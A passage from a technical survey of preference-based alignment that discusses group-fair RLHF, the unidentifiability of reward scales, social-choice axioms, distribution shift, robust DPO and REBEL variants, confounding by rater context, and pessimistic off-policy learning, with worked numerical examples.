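$$\min_{u}\;\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$. The groups need no labels. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best explains that rater's choices, refits the models, and repeats. Each step of reinforcement learning then improves the policy for the group that currently has the lowest reward.

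The MaxMin-RLHF paper proves that a policy trained on a single reward function falls further short of a policy tailored to one group when that group is small or has unusual preferences. When groups disagree, no single policy, including MaxMin-RLHF's, can match every group's tailored policy.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4 judged the trained policies better than the untrained model.

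| Group sizes | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The fall in accuracy is clear, but the win rates are less certain because they come from 50 prompts and have standard errors of about 7 percentage points. Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering an even mix of 60 simulated users, so the 1:1 row is probably the fairest comparison for MaxMin-RLHF.

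Siththaranjan and colleagues apply something like a quantile criterion without any groups. Their reward model learns a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number, so a policy can be trained for a high first percentile. They tested the model on HH, the dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the first percentile from one version of their model lowered this to 13%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

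### Why the scales do not match

Max-min welfare requires knowing which group is worse off, and comparisons cannot show that because they determine each group's rewards for a prompt only up to an additive constant. Suppose group 1 has rewards of 3 for A and 0 for B, while group 2 has 0 for A and 6 for B. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min policy gives A with probability 2/3, so that each group has an average reward of 2. Adding 2 to both of group 1's rewards lowers the probability of A to 4/9, and adding 6 instead lowers it to 0. All three versions fit the labels equally well, so the max-min policy depends on constants that training sets arbitrarily.

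Adding rewards avoids this problem, because a constant changes every policy's total by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum (plus a constant) is the only way to combine rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the data. This rules out max-min and Gini-weighted welfare, as well as the Nash criterion, which multiplies people's utilities.

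But even the sum needs a common unit. If rater $i$ has utilities $u_i$ and consistency $\gamma_i$, then

$$P_i(a\succ a')=\sigma\big(\gamma_i\,[u_i(a)-u_i(a')]\big),$$

and unlimited comparisons from this rater reveal only the product of $\gamma_i$ and the utility gap. In the 60–40 example, the minority's gap of 6 might mean that they care twice as much as the majority. It might also mean that they care equally and read twice as carefully. In that case the true average favours A by 0.6, and adding up the fitted rewards gives the wrong answer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Without further restrictions, comparisons cannot separate a rater's reward from the attention the rater pays or from habits such as preferring familiar formats.

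Economists face this problem when they infer welfare from choices, but they usually have more information. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) shows how to recover the distribution of a normalised utility from choice probabilities, and leaves the planner to decide how much weight to give different people. It applies this method to demand for private tuition in India, where families' choices involve prices and incomes. A rater choosing between two chatbot answers, by contrast, gives up nothing that could serve as a common unit.

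The groupwise guarantee needs less comparability than max-min does. It compares each group's welfare with what that group would get under its own best policy, so multiplying all of a group's utilities by the same factor leaves its distortion unchanged. But the guarantee still adds up utilities within each group.

### Would better data help?

Recording who gave each rating helps a little. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from the same rater are enough for an approximate correction to DPO. With labels from every type of rater on every pair, an exact method exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The reason is that, under Bradley–Terry, the odds of a unanimous verdict multiply:

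$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer }A)}{P(\text{all prefer }B)}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u},$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap for type $u$. A panel of three raters from the majority and two from the minority in the 60–40 example has a total gap of $-3$. That gives the correct average of $-0.6$ per rater, but such a panel is unanimous only about once in 9,000 times. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that trains the policy directly, without a reward model, can use the other verdicts and still be sure of reaching the right policy.

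Repeated ratings allow a developer to estimate each rater's reward gap. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that to rank models whose average utilities differ by at least $\Delta$, it is necessary and sufficient to have of the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats per rater and task, along with enough raters. If a response wins $W$ of $d$ repeats, one of their estimators of the reward gap is

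$$H_W-H_{d-W},\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k .$$

Its average is the first $d$ terms of an infinite series for the true gap, so the bias falls exponentially with $d$.

The number of repeats needed can be large, however. In the 60–40 example, ten repeats per rater give an average estimate of about $+0.31$, which still favours A. The sign becomes correct only after about 56 repeats, because someone with a gap of 6 picks the less preferred response about once in 400 times. Real datasets have far fewer votes per rater. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release of votes from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had fewer than three per user. The theory also needs independent repeats, but people would remember their earlier answers. Repetition does not solve the problem of scale either, because Aiyer and Shao assume that all raters share one known value of $\gamma$.

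Repeated measurements also use money that could pay for more people. Opocher (2026), in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, studies this trade-off for cash transfers to small businesses in India, where other entrepreneurs had ranked each owner's skill. He estimates that, on a limited budget, it is better to use two rankers per owner instead of five and enlarge the trial. The repeated rankings improve the measurement of a covariate, not the outcome, but developers must also choose between more measurements per person and more people.

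Asking raters *how much* better a response is would supply the missing intensities directly. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for this and finds that Bradley–Terry rewards predict such answers poorly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a least-squares regression on numerical scores converges to the average score. But people use scales differently. A developer could rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. With only two responses, every rater's gap becomes 1, and this choice of normalisation makes the majority's preferred response, A, win by 0.2.

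The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses. But *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how larger sets of responses can mislead a standard reward model. In its simulation, raters choose among one answer from GPT-3.5 and three similar ones from GPT-4. If 70% of raters prefer the GPT-4 style, they split their choices among three answers, so each gets about 23% while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The reward model then scores the less popular style higher.

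Training a separate reward model for each person or group makes the fullest use of the data, but it is resource-intensive. *MPO* (2025) reports that training against several reward models is also unstable, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reduces the resources needed by letting groups share part of the model. Separate models are most useful for personalisation, because choosing the best answer for each user doesn't require a common scale for comparing users. For a single policy, someone still has to choose that scale. *Projection Optimization* (2025), for example, can optimise welfare criteria ranging from the average to the worst case, but it assumes that all rewards lie on the same bounded scale.

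### Aggregating rankings instead

Some researchers conclude that developers should stop trying to add up utilities. Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, offers principles that depend only on how people rank the options. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) examines two of them. *Pareto optimality* requires the method to rank $a$ above $b$ if everyone prefers $a$. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the method to follow the majority preference on every pair of options whenever those preferences form a consistent ranking that the model can represent.

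Standard reward learning can violate both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the theorem for rewards that are linear in a response's features. Fitting such a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. The proof uses two responses with almost identical features. Misranking them barely affects the loss, so the fit to other pairs determines their order. A developer who cannot say how much each person gains could at least require the learned ranking to respect unanimous preferences.

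Defenders of RLHF can reply that the failure depends on the setting. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) adds that some voting axioms have no clear meaning for a reward model, which scores responses rather than electing a winner. Other axioms conflict with each other. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result.

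A more serious objection is that majority principles can require a worse outcome. They favour leaving out the information in the Pell Grant example and choosing A in the 60–40 example. Gölz and colleagues show that the conflict persists with better data. Most respectable voting rules avoid choosing a *Condorcet loser*, a response that loses to every other by majority vote. A small change to their example with the 19.9% minority makes the best response a Condorcet loser. Any rule that gives such a response no more than an equal share of probability therefore has a distortion of at least $D(\gamma)$, however many comparisons each person provides. Respecting the majority thus means losing part of the benefit of learning how much people care.

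Unanimity is easier to defend, since if everyone gains more from $a$, the average gain from $a$ is also higher. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) combines a version of unanimity with *population-proportional alignment*, in which a policy's probabilities reflect the sizes of the groups that hold each preference. If 60% of people favour A and 40% favour B, such a policy would give A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. This needs no judgment about who gains more, but it suits questions of taste better than the Pell Grant case, where a student who needs the information would get it only some of the time.

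## When prompts or raters differ from those in deployment

The guarantees so far assume that the records come from the population where the rule will be used, which is seldom true. The RECOVERY trial tested dexamethasone on patients in British hospitals, and doctors elsewhere then had to decide whether to use it. Similarly, developers collect ratings from a few thousand people on the prompts those people see, then release the model to millions of users who ask about other things.

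### Reweighting the records

Let $p(x)$ be the share of cases of kind $x$ in the data and $q(x)$ their share in use. Under *covariate shift*, $p$ and $q$ differ, but each action has the same distribution of outcomes for a given $x$. The welfare of a rule in use is then

$$V_q(\pi)=\sum_x q(x)\,\mu\big(x,\pi(x)\big)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mu\big(x,\pi(x)\big).$$

The second sum is an average over the old population, with each case multiplied by the *density ratio* $q(x)/p(x)$. An analyst can therefore estimate welfare in the new population from the old records by weighting each record by this ratio and dividing by the propensity. This works only if every kind of case that occurs in use also occurs in the data.

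Suppose a new response style raises the average rating by 0.3 on coding prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on chat. If 80% of the rated prompts are about code, the style looks good:

$$0.8\times0.3-0.2\times0.2=+0.20.$$

If only 30% of the prompts in deployment are about code, the style does harm:

$$0.3\times0.3-0.7\times0.2=-0.05.$$

The density ratio is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, for coding prompts and 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, for chat. Weighting the records by these ratios gives the right answer but makes the estimate less precise, because it depends mostly on the scarce chat prompts. If all ratings are equally noisy, 1,000 weighted records give about as precise an estimate as 390 records from deployment.

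A developer can't tabulate $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for free text, but can estimate their ratio by training a classifier to tell rated prompts from deployment prompts. If the training data has equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives a prompt probability $s$ of coming from deployment, the prompt's estimated weight is the ratio $s/(1-s)$. The weight is 9 when $s = 0.9$ and 999 when $s = 0.999$, so a few unusual prompts can dominate the estimate.

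### When the mix does not matter

The developer in this example had to use one style for everything. If the model can instead use the new style on coding prompts and the old one on chat, that rule is best whether code makes up 80% of prompts, 30% or any other share. The mix affects only how much the rule gains.

Kallus (2019) states the general result in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*. If the policy class contains a rule that picks the best action for every kind of case, multiplying the cases by any positive weights leaves the set of best rules unchanged. No other rule can beat this one on any single case, so none can beat it on a weighted average. If the class contains no such rule, choosing a rule involves trade-offs between cases, and the best choice depends on the weights. For example, the single new style is worth adopting only if more than 40% of prompts are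 about code.

A similar argument limits the damage when the learned rule is imperfect. If the class contains the case-by-case best rule, every rule's shortfall is zero or more on each case, so

$$\text{regret under }q\;\le\;\max_x\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\times\text{regret under }p.$$

In the example, the largest ratio is 3.5, so a rule with a regret of 0.01 in the data has a regret of at most 0.035 in deployment. This kind of limit does not hold for a restricted class. The single new style is the better of the two permitted choices at the old mix, so its regret there is zero, but its regret at the new mix is 0.05.

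The bound also explains why a mistake about a rare group can go unnoticed. Blanchet, Si and colleagues point out in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) that a wrong recommendation for such a group barely affects average performance in the old population, but lowers it substantially in a population where the group is common.

A language model sees the prompt and can answer code and chat differently, so it is closer to the unrestricted case than a hospital protocol is. With a fixed KL weight $\beta$ and a model that can represent any policy, the best policy for each prompt does not depend on how common the prompt is. It does depend on this if the developer instead fixes a budget for the *average* KL divergence, as in Kallus's later work on unknown link functions, because the value of $\beta$ that uses up the budget depends on the mix of prompts. A developer who chooses one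 setting for the whole system, such as a response length, also faces the restricted problem.

### Choosing a convenient population

If the mix does not affect the best rule, an analyst may as well learn from whichever mix gives the least noise. Kallus calls this *retargeting*. It is useful when doctors nearly always choose the same treatment for some patients, because the rare exceptions then get enormous inverse-propensity weights. With two actions and equally noisy outcomes, the best weight for a case is proportional to

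$$e(1\mid x)\,\big(1-e(1\mid x)\big),$$

which is largest where each treatment is equally likely and shrinks towards zero where one is rare.

Suppose doctors treat half of one group of patients and 2% of another group of the same size. Retargeting gives the first group about 13 times as much weight per patient. By Kallus's formulas, this reduces the variance due to noise in the outcomes by a factor of about 3.7.

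In his simulations, retargeting reduced regret by about a factor of ten when the class contained the best rule. When the class did not contain it, retargeting still helped at moderate sample sizes, whether or not the test population differed from the training one, but ordinary doubly robust learning did slightly better with very large samples.

Kallus also used a French experiment in which 43,977 unemployed people got standard services, intensive counselling from a public agency, or similar counselling from a private one. He took a fifth of them as training data and deleted people at rates that depended on their characteristics, so assignment was no longer random. He set each programme's cost equal to its average benefit, so a policy could gain only by matching programmes to people. Retargeting raised the gain by 27% with inverse propensity weighting and by 70% with doubly robust scores.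 The 70% increase was from a lower base, and doubly robust learning with retargeting still gained less than inverse propensity weighting without it, probably because the outcome model fitted badly.

Kallus recommends retargeting even for misspecified policy classes. He argues that the deployment population will differ from the training one anyway, so there is little reason to insist on the training mix. This is persuasive when overlap is poor and the misspecification is mild. But with a restricted class, retargeting makes the learned rule depend on how people happened to assign treatments in the past. If the developer in the style example had good overlap only on coding prompts, retargeting would favour the new style for everyone, which is the wrong choice when 30% of prompts are about code.

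### Guarding against an unknown shift

Density ratios require a sample of the new cases. Without one, an analyst can choose the rule that does best in the worst population within some distance of the data, an approach called *distributionally robust* learning. Blanchet and colleagues allow any distribution $P$ of cases and outcomes whose KL divergence from the data distribution $P_0$ is at most $\delta$. Their set therefore includes *concept drift*, a change in outcomes for the same $x$, as well as covariate shift. Searching over all such distributions sounds hopeless, but it reduces to a search for a single number $\alpha$:

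$$\min_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\le\delta}\mathbb E_P\big[Y(\pi(X))\big]=\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{-Y/\alpha}$ and rescales, which shifts weight towards bad outcomes. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same formula with the opposite sign in the exponent.

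In the style example, suppose the new style gains exactly 0.3 on every coding prompt and loses 0.2 on every chat prompt. At $\delta=0.1$, the worst mix has about 60% code, and the new style still gains 0.10. The worst-case gain falls to zero at $\delta=0.38$. Covering the actual shift to 30% code requires $\delta=0.58$, so a developer who guards against a shift of that size rejects the new style and forgoes a gain of 0.20 per prompt if the mix never changes.

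Blanchet and colleagues compare this loss to an insurance premium. They suggest choosing the largest $\delta$ for which the decision maker can accept the loss, or estimating $\delta$ from past differences between places, as they do with voters in different Michigan cities. They prove that the learned rule approaches the best robust rule at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

More ratings from the old population do not remove uncertainty about the population in deployment. Suppose the prompts in deployment will be either 80% or 30% code. Adopting the style risks a regret of 0.05, and rejecting it risks 0.20. Adopting it with probability 0.8 limits the expected regret to 0.04, and more old ratings cannot lower that limit.

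This kind of robustness also doesn't help choose between rules when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as survival or winning a comparison. The expectation in the formula then depends on the rule only through its success rate, so a rule with a higher success rate never has a lower robust value. An analyst with a binary outcome who is worried about a change in the mix of cases needs a method that allows only the distribution of covariates to shift.

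*Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (Mo, Qi and Liu, 2020) does this for restricted classes of treatment rules, and uses a small sample from the target population to choose how large a shift to allow. *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* (2020) warns that the method may be too cautious when the shift is large. A large shift requires a large set of possible populations, so the rule also guards against many that are very different from the target. The warning rests on a conjecture, but the style example has the same problem, because a set large enough to contain a mix with 30% code also contains mixes with over 90% code.

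The analyst must also decide whether to protect the level of the outcome or the gain from treatment. Suppose a hospital must give dexamethasone to all its Covid-19 patients or to none, and knows nothing about its future mix of patients. Death rates are highest when every patient is on a ventilator, and the drug saves lives among such patients, so protecting the level means treating everyone. The drug's effect is worst when every patient is breathing without support, because more of these patients died with the drug than without it, so protecting the gain means treating no one.

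In *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (2022), Adjaho and Christensen prove that the rule with the highest welfare in an experiment is already robust to shifts in outcomes alone, for a suitable definition of distance between populations. Intuitively, such a shift can lower every rule's average welfare by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. They develop separate methods for shifts in people's characteristics, where robustness can require a different rule.

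In *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023), Lei, Sahoo and Wager consider trials whose volunteers differ from the target population. They allow recorded characteristics to affect participation in any way, but assume that unrecorded ones change the odds of taking part only up to a fixed limit. The worst case for a treatment then depends on its average outcome and on the average among those who do worst. If the share of people with any given outcome in the target population can be between half and twice the share in the trial, the worst case is halfway between the trial's overall average and the average of its worst third. In the earlier example from Fan and colleagues, treatment raises a person's expected outcome from 20.5 to 21 but raises the standard deviation from 1 to 3. With normally distributed outcomes, the worst cases are about 19.4 with treatment and 20.0 without, so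 the robust rule does not treat. If the volunteers were representative after all, that decision lowers the person's expected outcome by half a point.

### Prompts, raters and preferences

Ratings can become unrepresentative because the mix of prompts changes, the mix of raters changes, or people's preferences change. Reweighting corrects only some of these changes. A change in the mix of prompts is covariate shift, so the ratings can be reweighted by density ratios. A change in the mix of raters is also covariate shift if $x$ includes the characteristics that affect people's preferences. For example, if a fifth of raters and half of users are over 50, each older rater's labels get a weight of 2.5 and each younger rater's labels get 0.625. If nobody recorded age, the same change looks like a change in people's preferences.

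Preferences for the same prompt can themselves change. The right answer to the South African question in PRISM changes when a new president takes office. The old labels then favour the wrong name, and no reweighting can correct this.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stressful working conditions may also alter what raters reward, so the same person could judge the same pair differently after weeks of reviewing distressing material. The labels would then reflect an average over raters' states. If many raters worked under the same conditions, collecting more labels would not remove the bias. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderation, and there is much less on preference ranking. Developers could record workload and previous tasks, include them in $x$ and reweight, provided some labels came from rested raters.

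### Reward models on unfamiliar comparisons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how reward models perform when only the mix of comparisons changes. They took UltraFeedback responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and labelled pairs using a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained the reward models on only the texts and labels, using sets of 15,000 pairs. Across these sets, the correlation between the pairs' differences in truthfulness and in instruction-following varied from 0 to 0.9. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and the other contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

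| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are probably harder for any model because the two differences partly cancel. The 4.8-point gap in the first row may therefore not come from the shift. The further 6.7-point fall down the last column shows the effect of the training data. Over the same range, accuracy on similar pairs falls by only 1.7 points, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly have revealed the problem.

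Conflicting pairs, in which each response is better on one of the two qualities, show how raters trade one quality against the other. If the score differences are normally distributed, these pairs make up half of the data when the correlation is 0 but only 14% when it is 0.9. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole. Reweighting could help here because the labelling rule stays the same, but it would rely heavily on the few conflicting pairs.

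### Robust versions of preference training

Several groups have applied distributionally robust learning to language models since 2025. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) compares robust versions of DPO with robust versions of REBEL. REBEL uses least squares to fit changes in the policy's log-probabilities to reward differences from an existing reward model.

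The KL version of either method weights each training example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the example's current loss and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight depends on it. With $\tau=1$, an example with a loss of 2.3 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 0.3. This weighting prepares the model for a population with more of the cases it handles badly, but it may also amplify mistaken labels, which tend to have high losses. The Wasserstein version instead penalises losses that change sharply when the data change slightly. A third version measures distance by the $\chi^2$ divergence.

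Sahu and Wells trained two Llama models on prompts from HelpSteer2, a general instruction dataset. A reward model, ArmoRM, chose the preferred responses. They then tested the models on HH without further training. A "win" in the table means training raised the model's log-probability of the response HH raters preferred, relative to the one they rejected.

| Method | Llama 1B, wins | Llama 8B, wins |
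|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| DPO, Wasserstein | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| DPO, KL | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL, $\chi^2$ | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Robustness added 1.3 to 2.5 points to DPO and 1.9 to 3.5 to REBEL. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The paper's claim that all REBEL variants beat all DPO variants is true only of the robust ones, since ordinary REBEL scores lower than KL-robust DPO at both sizes.

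Nobody judged new responses from these models, so a win is weaker evidence than it sounds. The test also changes the prompts and the source of the preferences at the same time, from ArmoRM's scores in training to human choices in HH, so it cannot show which kind of shift the robust methods handle. Results on HelpSteer2 itself would have helped show how much performance these methods give up when nothing changes.

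In another experiment, Sahu and Wells changed the preferences directly. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on a reward that gave anger a weight of 0.1 and fear 0.9, and then varied the weights from one extreme to the other. The average reward under DPO and ordinary REBEL fell steadily as the weights moved away from those in training, while the $\chi^2$ version kept a high reward throughout. So robust training can limit the loss from a change in preferences. But the old labels don't show which way preferences have moved, so training has to guard against a range of possible changes.

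The same paper proves that the robust policy's squared parameter error shrinks at the rate $d/n$ for $d$ features, the same rate as without robustness. Sahu and Wells conclude that robustness does not reduce statistical efficiency. The rate describes how quickly training approaches the robust policy as the data grows, and that policy may still be worse than the ordinary one if the population stays the same. The result also assumes linear rewards, a policy with fixed features, and good coverage of those features under every distribution in the set.

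### When users write the prompts they rate

In many datasets, people rate responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar represent this with a causal graph. A rater's context $C$, such as expertise or purpose, has arrows to the prompt and to the rewards the rater assigns. The prompt and the two responses also have arrows to the rewards, which determine the label. Since $C$ affects both the prompt and the label, it is a confounder.

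Their example of medical experts and laypeople shows the consequences once it has numbers. Suppose experts prefer an answer full of jargon 80% of the time and laypeople 20% of the time, whatever the topic. Experts write 90% of the niche questions and 10% of the ordinary ones. On niche questions, jargon wins

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$$

of comparisons, and on ordinary questions 26%. A model trained on these labels will usually give the wrong answer to a layperson who asks a niche question.

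Doctors create a similar problem, known as *confounding by indication*, when they give a drug mainly to the sickest patients. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 10% to 8% in mild cases and from 40% to 32% in severe ones, and the two groups are equally large. If doctors treat 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones, about 27% of treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients. An analyst who ignored severity would conclude that the drug increases the risk of death, when it actually lowers that risk by a fifth in both groups.

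Confounding in the preference data does less harm than confounding by indication, which leads to the wrong treatment even if the population never changes. Each rater sees both responses, and the model that generates them has no information about the rater beyond the prompt, so the responses to a given prompt don't depend on $C$. The comparison *between responses to one prompt* is therefore fair for the people who write that prompt. If the same kinds of people ask niche questions in deployment, 74% of those comparing these answers will prefer jargon, and a model that is given only the prompt should use it. The learned reward goes wrong when different kinds of people start writing the same prompts, for instance when a tool for doctors opens to the public.

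Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on HH, where the raters judging helpfulness wrote ordinary requests and those judging harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective, such as the helpfulness of answers to the provocative prompts. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective.

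They trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons each. The base model receives the rater's objective as an extra input. The two-headed model builds one representation of the text and passes it to a separate scorer for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the objective from that representation, and trains the representation to make the prediction inaccurate. This is meant to remove information about the type of prompt that is only incidentally correlated with the objective. The table gives each model's accuracy on new comparisons.

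| Matching prompts in training | Base, mismatched | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

The adversarial model performs best on mismatched prompts as long as the training data includes some of them. If it includes none, all three models do only slightly better than chance. A developer who tested only matched prompts would see accuracy rise as the confounding became complete.

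The remedy requires a record of each rater's objective, which most datasets lack. It could also remove useful information, because the right answer often depends on the type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for reasons, or using background information about them. Such measures are noisy. For treatment rules, Opocher shows that a noisy measure of a hidden trait improves worst-case performance only if the differences in treatment effect that the trait explains outweigh the added error and the greater complexity of the rules.

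Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the arrow from $C$ to the prompt. With equal numbers of experts and laypeople, jargon would then win 50% of comparisons on both kinds of question, which correctly shows that the topic makes no difference. But experts and laypeople would still want different answers. For a model that is given only the prompt, the randomised labels would be a worse guide than the original ones as long as experts keep asking most of the niche questions. If the developer recorded raters' expertise, reweighting the labels by expertise would fix this.

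Randomising a fifth of the prompts may be a reasonable compromise. In a dataset like HH, half of the reassigned prompts would match the rater's objective by chance, so 90% would match overall. In the experiment, lowering the match rate from 100% to 90% raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched prompts from 53.5% to 58.9%. But the experiment used synthetic labels for those prompts, and real raters might have no settled opinion about answers to questions they would never ask. A layperson comparing two answers about a rare cancer, for example, may guess.

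## Responses the data do not cover

Reweighting can prepare a model for new prompts only if the ratings include similar prompts. The overlap condition similarly requires that any response the new policy may write had a real chance of appearing in the data. Training makes this condition harder to meet, because its purpose is to make the model write responses that the old model seldom wrote.

### How rare actions mislead

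Suppose 60% of patients with a disease survive on the usual treatment and 50% survive on a rival treatment. In a sample of 1,000 patients, each has a 1% chance of getting the rival. Inverse propensity weighting counts each survivor on the rival treatment 100 times. There are about five such survivors, and each adds 10 percentage points to the treatment's estimated survival rate. The standard error is about 22 points for the rival treatment and 1.6 for the usual one, so EWM picks the wrong treatment in about 31% of such samples. If nobody got the rival treatment, weighting would put its survival rate at zero, and any estimate from an outcome model would be a guess.

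In *Policy learning "without" overlap*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) separate the two estimation errors behind the EWM regret bound. The error in the estimate for the best rule is unavoidable. The error for the chosen rule is harder to control, since EWM may have chosen that rule only because its estimate was too high.

### Weights for whole responses

The weight of a response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small changes multiply. Suppose that at each of 200 positions the old model writes its most likely token with probability 0.9, and the new model writes that same token with probability 0.945, which is 5% higher. A response with the most likely token at every position has a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A typical response from the old model has 20 less likely tokens and a weight of 0.04. The weights average one, but about 2% of the old responses account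 for more than half of that average.

The *coverage coefficient* measures how much this matters for a policy $\pi$:

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The coefficient equals 1 if the two policies agree, and 86 in this example. With weighting alone, 100,000 ratings of the old model's responses are therefore roughly as informative as 1,200 ratings of the new model's. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the coefficient exceeds four billion.

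The usual remedy is *clipping*, which caps the weights. Xu and colleagues capped theirs at 100. In this example, that cap lowers the average squared weight from 86 to 26, but it also lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.91. A policy that won every comparison would then have an estimated win rate of 91%. If outcomes are never negative, clipping always underestimates welfare, especially for policies far from the reference policy. This bias discourages risky policies, but its size has no fixed relation to how uncertain the estimate is.

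*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives guarantees for learning from ratings of whole sequences. These guarantees depend on how well the data cover each step, which can be far better than how well they cover whole sequences. This helps when many histories lead to the same state, as when patients with different pasts are in the same condition. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so by the last token the two kinds of coverage are the same.

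### Choosing by a lower bound

Jin and colleagues keep the weights and change how the method chooses. Their *pessimistic* rule maximises a lower confidence bound, $\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)$, where $R(\pi)$ is a margin of error for that particular rule. If every estimate is within its margin, then for any rule $\pi$ in the class

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi)-2R(\pi).$$

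Regret is at most twice the margin of the *best* rule. The chosen rule's own margin does not enter this bound, so it does not matter how badly the data cover the other rules. If the best rule's actions all have a propensity of at least $\kappa_*$, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{v/(\kappa_* n)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $v$ is the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to several actions. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. If the data cover the best rule badly but a nearly best rule well, the pessimistic rule does almost as well as the nearly best one.

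In the example with two treatments, the pessimistic rule, which subtracts two estimated standard errors, cuts the share of wrong choices from 31% to about 0.2%. But if 70% of patients survived with the rival treatment, EWM would correctly choose it in about 62% of samples, and the pessimistic rule in only 2%. Pessimism reduces the risk of choosing a treatment that looks good only by chance, but it also misses real improvements that the data barely cover.

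The theoretical margins are also far too wide for most studies. In the job-training data, with rules based on a straight line and earnings rescaled to between 0 and 1, the prescribed margin for every rule is at least 1, the full range of earnings. Jin and colleagues therefore choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, a procedure the theorem does not cover. The method also needs known propensities, which most hospital records lack.

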